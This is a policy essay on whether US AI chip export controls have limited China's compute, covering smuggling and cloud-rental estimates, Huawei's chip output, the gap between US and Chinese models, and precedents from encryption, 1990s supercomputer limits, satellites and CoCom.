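China has much less AI compute than the United States, and its share does not seem to be growing. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch works largely from customs records. These are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips have to cross a border (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

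Customs records are least reliable for smuggled chips, and they can't show who rents a chip after it arrives. Smuggling or rentals could make China's real position better than these shares suggest.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had probably brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. This is the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are compared by computing power, so a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

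Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that these cases represented about a quarter of all smuggling. After discounting for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it got 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gave 700,000. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and could find them fairly easily because selling these chips is legal inside China.

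Two cases make up about 90% of the listed total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the inventory gap doesn't prove it. The firmest evidence covers far fewer chips, such as the 1,776 H100s in a plea deal in the case against a company called Hao Global.

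Other researchers have reached similar totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
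| Zakaria | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. Epoch's two methods also draw on some of the same cases, so its combined range may be too narrow.

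Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have little reason to deceive Chinese ones. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, and the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

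C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, used Chinese procurement records to identify buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is tiny, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, and the controls were meant to prevent sales to such buyers.

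The highest recent figure comes from Nanos and colleagues, who say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that would be 1.2 million H100s, or more in H100-equivalents if many are newer chips. They published the estimate in December 2026, so it may include another year of smuggling.

Even a very high estimate of smuggling would leave China well behind. Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding 1.6 million smuggled ones would raise its share to about 13 per cent.

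### Chips rented abroad

Rented compute is a much larger unknown. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take them home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025). US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips this way until the remote access rule of November 2026.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, and the high end is several times what China had at home. According to the post, no cloud provider is known to tell the public or the US government how much it rents to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials need customer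 checks to find out how China uses compute and gets around the existing rules.

So the controls may have done much more to keep chips out of China than to keep Chinese companies from using them. The November rule was meant to change that, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated this from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on four buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much power the computers can use. This gave 286 megawatts. Three of the four buildings were already running. They assumed Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it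 was selling four months earlier, which would mean about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Since a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, the running buildings hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, how busy they are or how well Huawei's software uses them. One site also can't represent the whole country, though Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 is 14 times Horinger's size and has more than half as much compute as Epoch's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025.

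Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a similar figure. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that supply an AI processor with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei producing about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. This forecast assumes that Huawei can't get foreign memory.

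Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

But Huawei's chips are already useful. DeepSeek says the newer Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026).

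Answering users' questions takes far fewer linked chips than training a leading model, but Chinese companies say they can train models on domestic chips too. Meituan, a delivery and technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. That would be a large model, but size alone doesn't show how good it is or how the cost of training it compares with using Nvidia's chips.

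### The gap between models

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States would still have far more chips. In late 2026, Parekh, in *AI*, put the American lead at nine months, up from a previous three to six. At about the same time, one of Reuters' sources on the NSA's cryptography plans mentioned estimates of only 90 days.

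These figures are hard to compare. A lead in months usually means the time a Chinese model takes to reach a score an American model has already reached, so the lead depends on which test is used. This measure also leaves out models that American companies have not released. Parekh notes that Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which lets them catch up without matching the original developer's compute.

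A shortage of chips may have other effects that test scores don't capture. A company with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if its best model is excellent. RAND expected the American advantage in compute to matter most in the wider economy. If RAND is right, judging the controls only by the gap between American and Chinese models will underestimate their effect. But a lead of a few months is much less than some supporters wanted if their goal was to keep dangerous abilities out of China for years.

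### How much of this is due to the controls?

Every claim about the effect of the chip controls since 2022 depends on a guess about what Chinese companies would have bought without them. They might have bought fewer chips than American companies anyway, because they earn less from AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the controls may have reduced that revenue by limiting how much computing Chinese companies had to sell.

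Shortages of electricity and buildings are less likely explanations for China's low share of AI compute. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, but Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi tracked over 1,000 facilities for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) and counted more than 24 gigawatts. That is over 40 per cent of American capacity, far above China's share of AI compute. However, much of this capacity serves ordinary computing, and an old data centre can't necessarily house AI chips.

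The rules also changed too often for a simple before-and-after comparison. Chinese companies legally bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington restricted H20 sales in April 2025. Over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in the next three months, according to a *Financial Times* investigation cited by Epoch AI, so smuggling replaced part of the lost supply. The United States relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, so some of China's chip shortage since then has been due to its own government's policy.

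Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, because a chip or component bought before a rule still works afterwards. They also make it harder to tell what China can manufacture. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two processors and a 910B contains one, so those sales used about 2.4 million processors. If Huawei did get more than 2 million processors from TSMC through front companies, as CSIS reports, that stockpile could have supplied most of those it sold. Huawei's sales would then overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

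Enforcement was also uneven. Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, but no charges were public by 1 December 2026. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips only in 2025, under American pressure. Its officials have since intercepted $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Poor results may therefore be due to weak enforcement, which would make them little evidence of what a well-enforced rule could do.

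The case that the controls have had an effect is strongest in chipmaking. Huawei's engineers have to use older manufacturing processes and scarce memory because the controls block better equipment and foreign supplies, which directly limits what Huawei can produce. The link to the gap between American and Chinese models is much weaker, since developers can rent chips, copy methods and train more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that scarcity probably encouraged many of the Chinese innovations that other developers now use.

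### What the controls have cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, and its revenue from data-centre chips was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. The real loss from a refused sale depends on whether another buyer wants the same manufacturing capacity. American officials evidently think capacity is tight. Companies applying to sell H200s to China must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

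China is also spending heavily on substitutes. Hart reports plans to invest $532 billion in computing infrastructure over five years, and says Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Beijing's main chip programmes predate the controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips while those were still clearly worse. Those sales give Huawei income and experience it might not otherwise have had.

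The Council on Foreign Relations argues that looser rules would also do harm. It calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Actual sales were far lower, partly because Beijing was slow to let the chips in.

Some of the economic harm falls on countries that are cooperating with Washington. In November 2026, while Malaysia was working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling, its banks halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres because they expected new American controls. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, attributes that figure to banking executives. The licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries followed within a week.

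### Megaspeed, Huang's testimony and the defence bill

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that the servers weigh nearly two tons. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. By 2 December 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. He said in his defence that Nvidia had not known, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). A Republican senator asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company.

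The next day, senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). One allegation is that Nvidia interfered with the investigation. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". On 8 December, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* (Holt, 2026) reported the first charges, against an executive who had worked with Megaspeed. No court has tested the charges yet, and they don't establish what happened to the 50,000 missing GPUs or what Nvidia knew.

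Congress was meanwhile preparing to tighten the controls by law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the plan needed. Bloomberg expected the full package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of passing, but they were not yet law.

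One bill, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters verify where their chips are. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, which could close gaps in the controls but also cause more friction. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials already refuse such sales by default, so the bill would mainly stop them from changing that policy.

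## Does the encryption precedent show that chip controls will fail?

Critics of the chip controls expect them to fail as the encryption controls did. James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, makes this case in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* and in a longer article for CEPA, another Washington think tank. He argues that when the United States refuses to sell something, foreigners buy or build a replacement and American companies lose the market. His examples include machine tools, satellites, encryption, drones and computer processors in the early 2000s. *H200*, a version he republished during the dispute over that chip, predicts a similar result for the AI Diffusion Rule.

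Sidley's newspaper column *Crossed Wires* (2025) likewise treats controls on encryption, satellites and AI chips as the same mistake, and says that innovation "leaks, spreads, recombines and resurfaces in unexpected places". *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also considers chip controls futile, because he thinks China can make up for weaker chips with its other advantages.

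### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Foreigners who cannot buy the controlled item can copy it, smuggle it or find something good enough elsewhere.
2. A refusal gives them and their government a stronger reason to do so.
3. They will succeed before the delay has done the controlling country much good.
4. Meanwhile, that country's own companies lose sales, and with them money for research.

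The critics conclude that the control will fail and leave the country that imposed it weaker.

Even the encryption controls fit this only in part. Foreigners did find substitutes, but the controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products long enough to help the NSA. The loss of sales was also temporary. Lewis himself says in his CEPA article that American companies outcompeted foreign rivals once the restrictions ended.

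### Code, chips and model weights

The table compares encryption software with AI chips and with models whose weights anyone can download.

| | Encryption software, 1990s | Advanced AI chips | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | About $30,000 for an H100 | Almost nothing |
| Producers | Any competent programmer | A few designers, who rely mostly on TSMC and ASML | A few developers can train a leading model, but anyone can copy it |
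| Foreign substitutes | At least 167 strong products by 1999 | Huawei's chips, which are weaker and scarce | Chinese models, months behind the best American ones |
| Visibility of a violation | Very low | Low for a few chips, high for a huge data centre | Very low |
| Value of a delay | Each year left more messages readable | Depends on how soon AI becomes much more powerful | Little once the file is public |
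| Effect on other people | Mainly protects the user, but can hide crimes | Depends on what the owner computes | Depends on what the user does |

Published weights closely resemble encryption software, and so do algorithms. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that developers can now improve models through better design and more efficient algorithms, without the best chips. It credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. Even at the slowest rate Peter Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability will fall a thousandfold in a little over six years, so a limit on chips cannot keep that ability out of reach for long.

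Chatham House still favours controls, but it wants governments to use several at once because it expects people to get around any single one. These include limits on training compute, identity checks for cloud customers and rules about who may send which queries to a model. A cypherpunk who argued that chip controls are futile might be alarmed to see the same argument used to justify these measures.

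The comparison with encryption works less well for the chips themselves. Lewis writes in his CSIS article that chips are hard to restrict because companies make billions of them. That is true of chips in general, but AI data-centre chips are a tiny fraction of the total. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in May 2025 by ITIF, another Washington think tank, reported that analysts expected Huawei's newest chips to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. Huawei's 910C came fairly close to the H100, but the company has struggled to make enough AI chips even for its Chinese customers.

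Critics can reply that China does not need to match Nvidia's output. About 38,000 of Huawei's 910C chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, if developers could use them as efficiently as Nvidia's. Huawei had sold more than twenty times that many by the end of March 2026. A chip shortage therefore probably cannot prevent one determined developer from training a model with that much compute.

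Neither Lewis nor ITIF believes that technology controls always fail. Both make an exception for the machines that manufacture chips. ITIF writes, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Lewis says that restrictions on these machines "have set China back years" and recommends selling China chips but not the means to produce them.

Controls on the machines also encourage substitution. Chinese companies supplied less than 15 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls and 35 per cent in 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project. In December 2025 Beijing told companies seeking permission for new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment domestically. The critics' exception therefore depends on how long substitution takes, and a lithography machine takes much longer to replace than a cipher. Supporters of chip controls can make the same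 argument about chips, although a chip is easier to replace than the machine that makes it.

Lewis would answer that Chinese companies still prefer American chips, so selling them reduces the demand for Chinese ones. This is a good point about the companies, but the Chinese government has held up imports that Washington had approved, and seems to want a domestic industry regardless. A chip sold today also adds to China's compute immediately, while Huawei would need years to turn the money it gains from a refused sale into better factories.

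How long export controls need to delay China depends on the purpose of the delay. The International Center for Law & Economics asks whether AI will transform the world within two or three years or only after a decade or more. A one-year delay could cover much of the period that matters if the change is close, but if it is far off, China has time to develop its own substitutes for what it cannot buy. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war between the United States and China.

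The difference in the last row of the table affects how much a leaky control is worth, though not how easily an item spreads. When the encryption controls worked, they left honest people's messages easier for others to read. Keeping a chip out of China does not weaken anyone's security in the same way. Even a short delay might protect people everywhere if the chip would have helped train a model that could design a virus, but the control does only harm if the chip would have gone to a hospital.

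### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

The export controls on powerful computers are a closer precedent for AI chip controls. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American companies had built almost all of them. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003), the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales.

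Officials set the limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. China and Russia were in the third tier, where civilian buyers needed a licence for a computer above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers needed one above 2,000. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the old military limit would have covered nearly all of them.

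The government kept raising the limits. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, shows that the limit announced in January 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1993 level. The limit had doubled about every ten months on average. Buyers could also link weaker machines into a cluster. The GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

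Lewis cites both problems as reasons to expect chip controls to fail. Clustering does matter for AI. One expert estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800s, a weaker chip made for China, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. But tripling the number of chips is a serious expense when a training run needs tens of thousands. Clustering was much less of a burden when fifteen fast desktops could, on paper, exceed the 2001 computer limit.

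The evidence on computers was also more mixed than Lewis suggests. To justify raising the export limit in 2002, the administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling computers as powerful as the new limit allowed. The GAO asked them and found that only one, the American company Unisys, was making such a machine. Officials had relied on information from the industry, which wanted the limit raised. A Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not do everything a single powerful computer could. The GAO noted that the change would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build.

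Violations involving computers could also sometimes be reversed, whereas no government could have recovered every copy of PGP. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but after two years of negotiations agreed to move them to a commercial centre. A Sun computer that had reached a Chinese military research institute was returned to the United States in 1997. However, until 1998 China did not allow American officials to check how buyers used exported computers, and in January 2002 the Commerce Department still had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

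In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) offer a better test than a list of past failures. They argue that export controls on computers can work only if important security problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and some feature of the computers makes them controllable. They judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

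Training a leading AI model meets all three conditions fairly well, because it takes an enormous number of specialised chips and China has the engineers to use them. A small model for designing proteins does not meet all three, because it does not need powerful computers. AI also makes it harder to choose a limit. In the 1990s, officials raised the limit as fast computers became common. With AI, they would have to lower the limit to keep a given ability out of reach as algorithms improve, even while ordinary chips were getting faster.

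### Satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. American companies allegedly helped China find the cause, and Congress feared that they had also helped China's missile programme. In response, it passed a law treating all commercial satellites as munitions from 1999. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which fell outside the American arms export rules. The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05.

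Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that critics have made too much of that fall in the American share. Industry figures count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the sale, which means that much of the high share in the late 1990s came from satellites sold under the earlier munitions rules. The fall also coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American space companies. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 per cent, with the strict rules still in force. The most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts that needed a licence.

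Hoffner's dates also undermine Sidley's claim that the controls led directly to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000. If that satellite took the usual three years or more to develop, work on it began before the 1999 controls.

Hoffner agrees that the rules cost American companies some business. In one survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or 17 per cent of American foreign sales in the sector. In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State concluded that munitions controls on commercial satellites were not effective, because other countries sold equivalents with fewer restrictions. They proposed moving ordinary satellites to the Commerce Department's list and keeping the strictest controls for the most sensitive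 items. Congress let the change go ahead but kept the ban on sales to China.

The two departments' reasoning applies to goods that several countries already sell. It would apply to AI chips if Huawei could export good ones in large numbers.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) lasted from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that CoCom's history should make Americans pessimistic about controls on China.

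Soviet agents stole Western technology or bought it through front companies. The Pentagon calculated that they had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Some Western companies sold willingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines that the Soviet Union used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

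These estimates still put the United States several years ahead. In 1978, a Pentagon official who had directed its export controls estimated that they had contributed to a two-to-five-year lead in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably helped, but think the Soviet economy's failings mattered more. Soviet factories obtained a lot of foreign technology but struggled to use it. For example, managers at one chemical plant made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to add "using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

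Girish Sastry, who led the 2024 paper on compute, and Oskar Galeev judge CoCom more favourably, writing in ChinaTalk that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Some of their evidence is the same, though. Soviet organisations competed for scarce computers, and a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee might all pursue the same IBM machine. Sastry and Galeev also warn that CoCom struggled even in unusually favourable conditions.

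Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. CoCom may have helped keep Soviet technology several years behind, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a dangerous military rival. That record offers some encouragement to supporters of chip controls who want a temporary lead, but none to anyone who hopes to keep China permanently weak.

China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Its companies are much better at using and improving foreign technology. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States and its allies still dominate the most advanced chip production, as they dominated advanced technology in the Cold War. But Lind and Mastanduno expect this kind of advantage to be most useful in the short term, before China has had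 time to adapt. A short-term advantage suits Anthropic's aim of a lead by 2028 better than it would suit a plan to restrict China for decades.

Galeev and Sastry want the government to track chips after they leave the factory, because CoCom often lost sight of controlled goods at that point. Wolf, a former head of US export controls, argues that controls by one country eventually become ineffective and that other producer countries should join. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that a new formal alliance would help. They fear that forcing countries to choose sides would drive away some, such as South Korea, and they advise Washington to keep its list of controlled goods short.

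### Cost and state power

Critics often add that the controls cost too much and give the state dangerous power. Either could be true even if the controls work.

The Internet Governance Project cites Federal Reserve economists who estimated that US export controls since 2010 had reduced the total market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets. These figures cover many controls besides those on AI chips, and they do not measure any benefit to American security, such as how far a control has delayed a weapons laboratory. ITIF objects more generally that American chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for their next products. Losing Chinese sales would be a more serious problem if demand outside China fell.

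A control can also fail and still be expensive, because smugglers ignore it while law-abiding companies lose sales and pay for lawyers.

Krige and Daniels, historians of American export controls, warn that asking only whether controls work oversimplifies their effects. The 2022 limits on helping advanced Chinese chip factories applied even to American citizens and permanent residents who lived in China. Krige and Daniels think controls on knowledge also put pressure on academic freedom and raise questions under the First Amendment. Foreigners have long resented the reach of the American rules. In 1984 a memo writer at the British computer company ICL complained of "technological imperialism". Lind and Mastanduno report that, under a December 2024 rule, the United States can claim authority over some foreign-made chipmaking equipment if the factory that produced it contains a single American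 chip.

Better enforcement would answer the complaint that controls do not work, but it would make this complaint more serious. Controls also tend to spread. In the 1980s American officials tried to keep personal computers on the restricted list even though they were widely sold. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of controls on only a few critical technologies, but repeatedly expanded them. One of its former officials told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."
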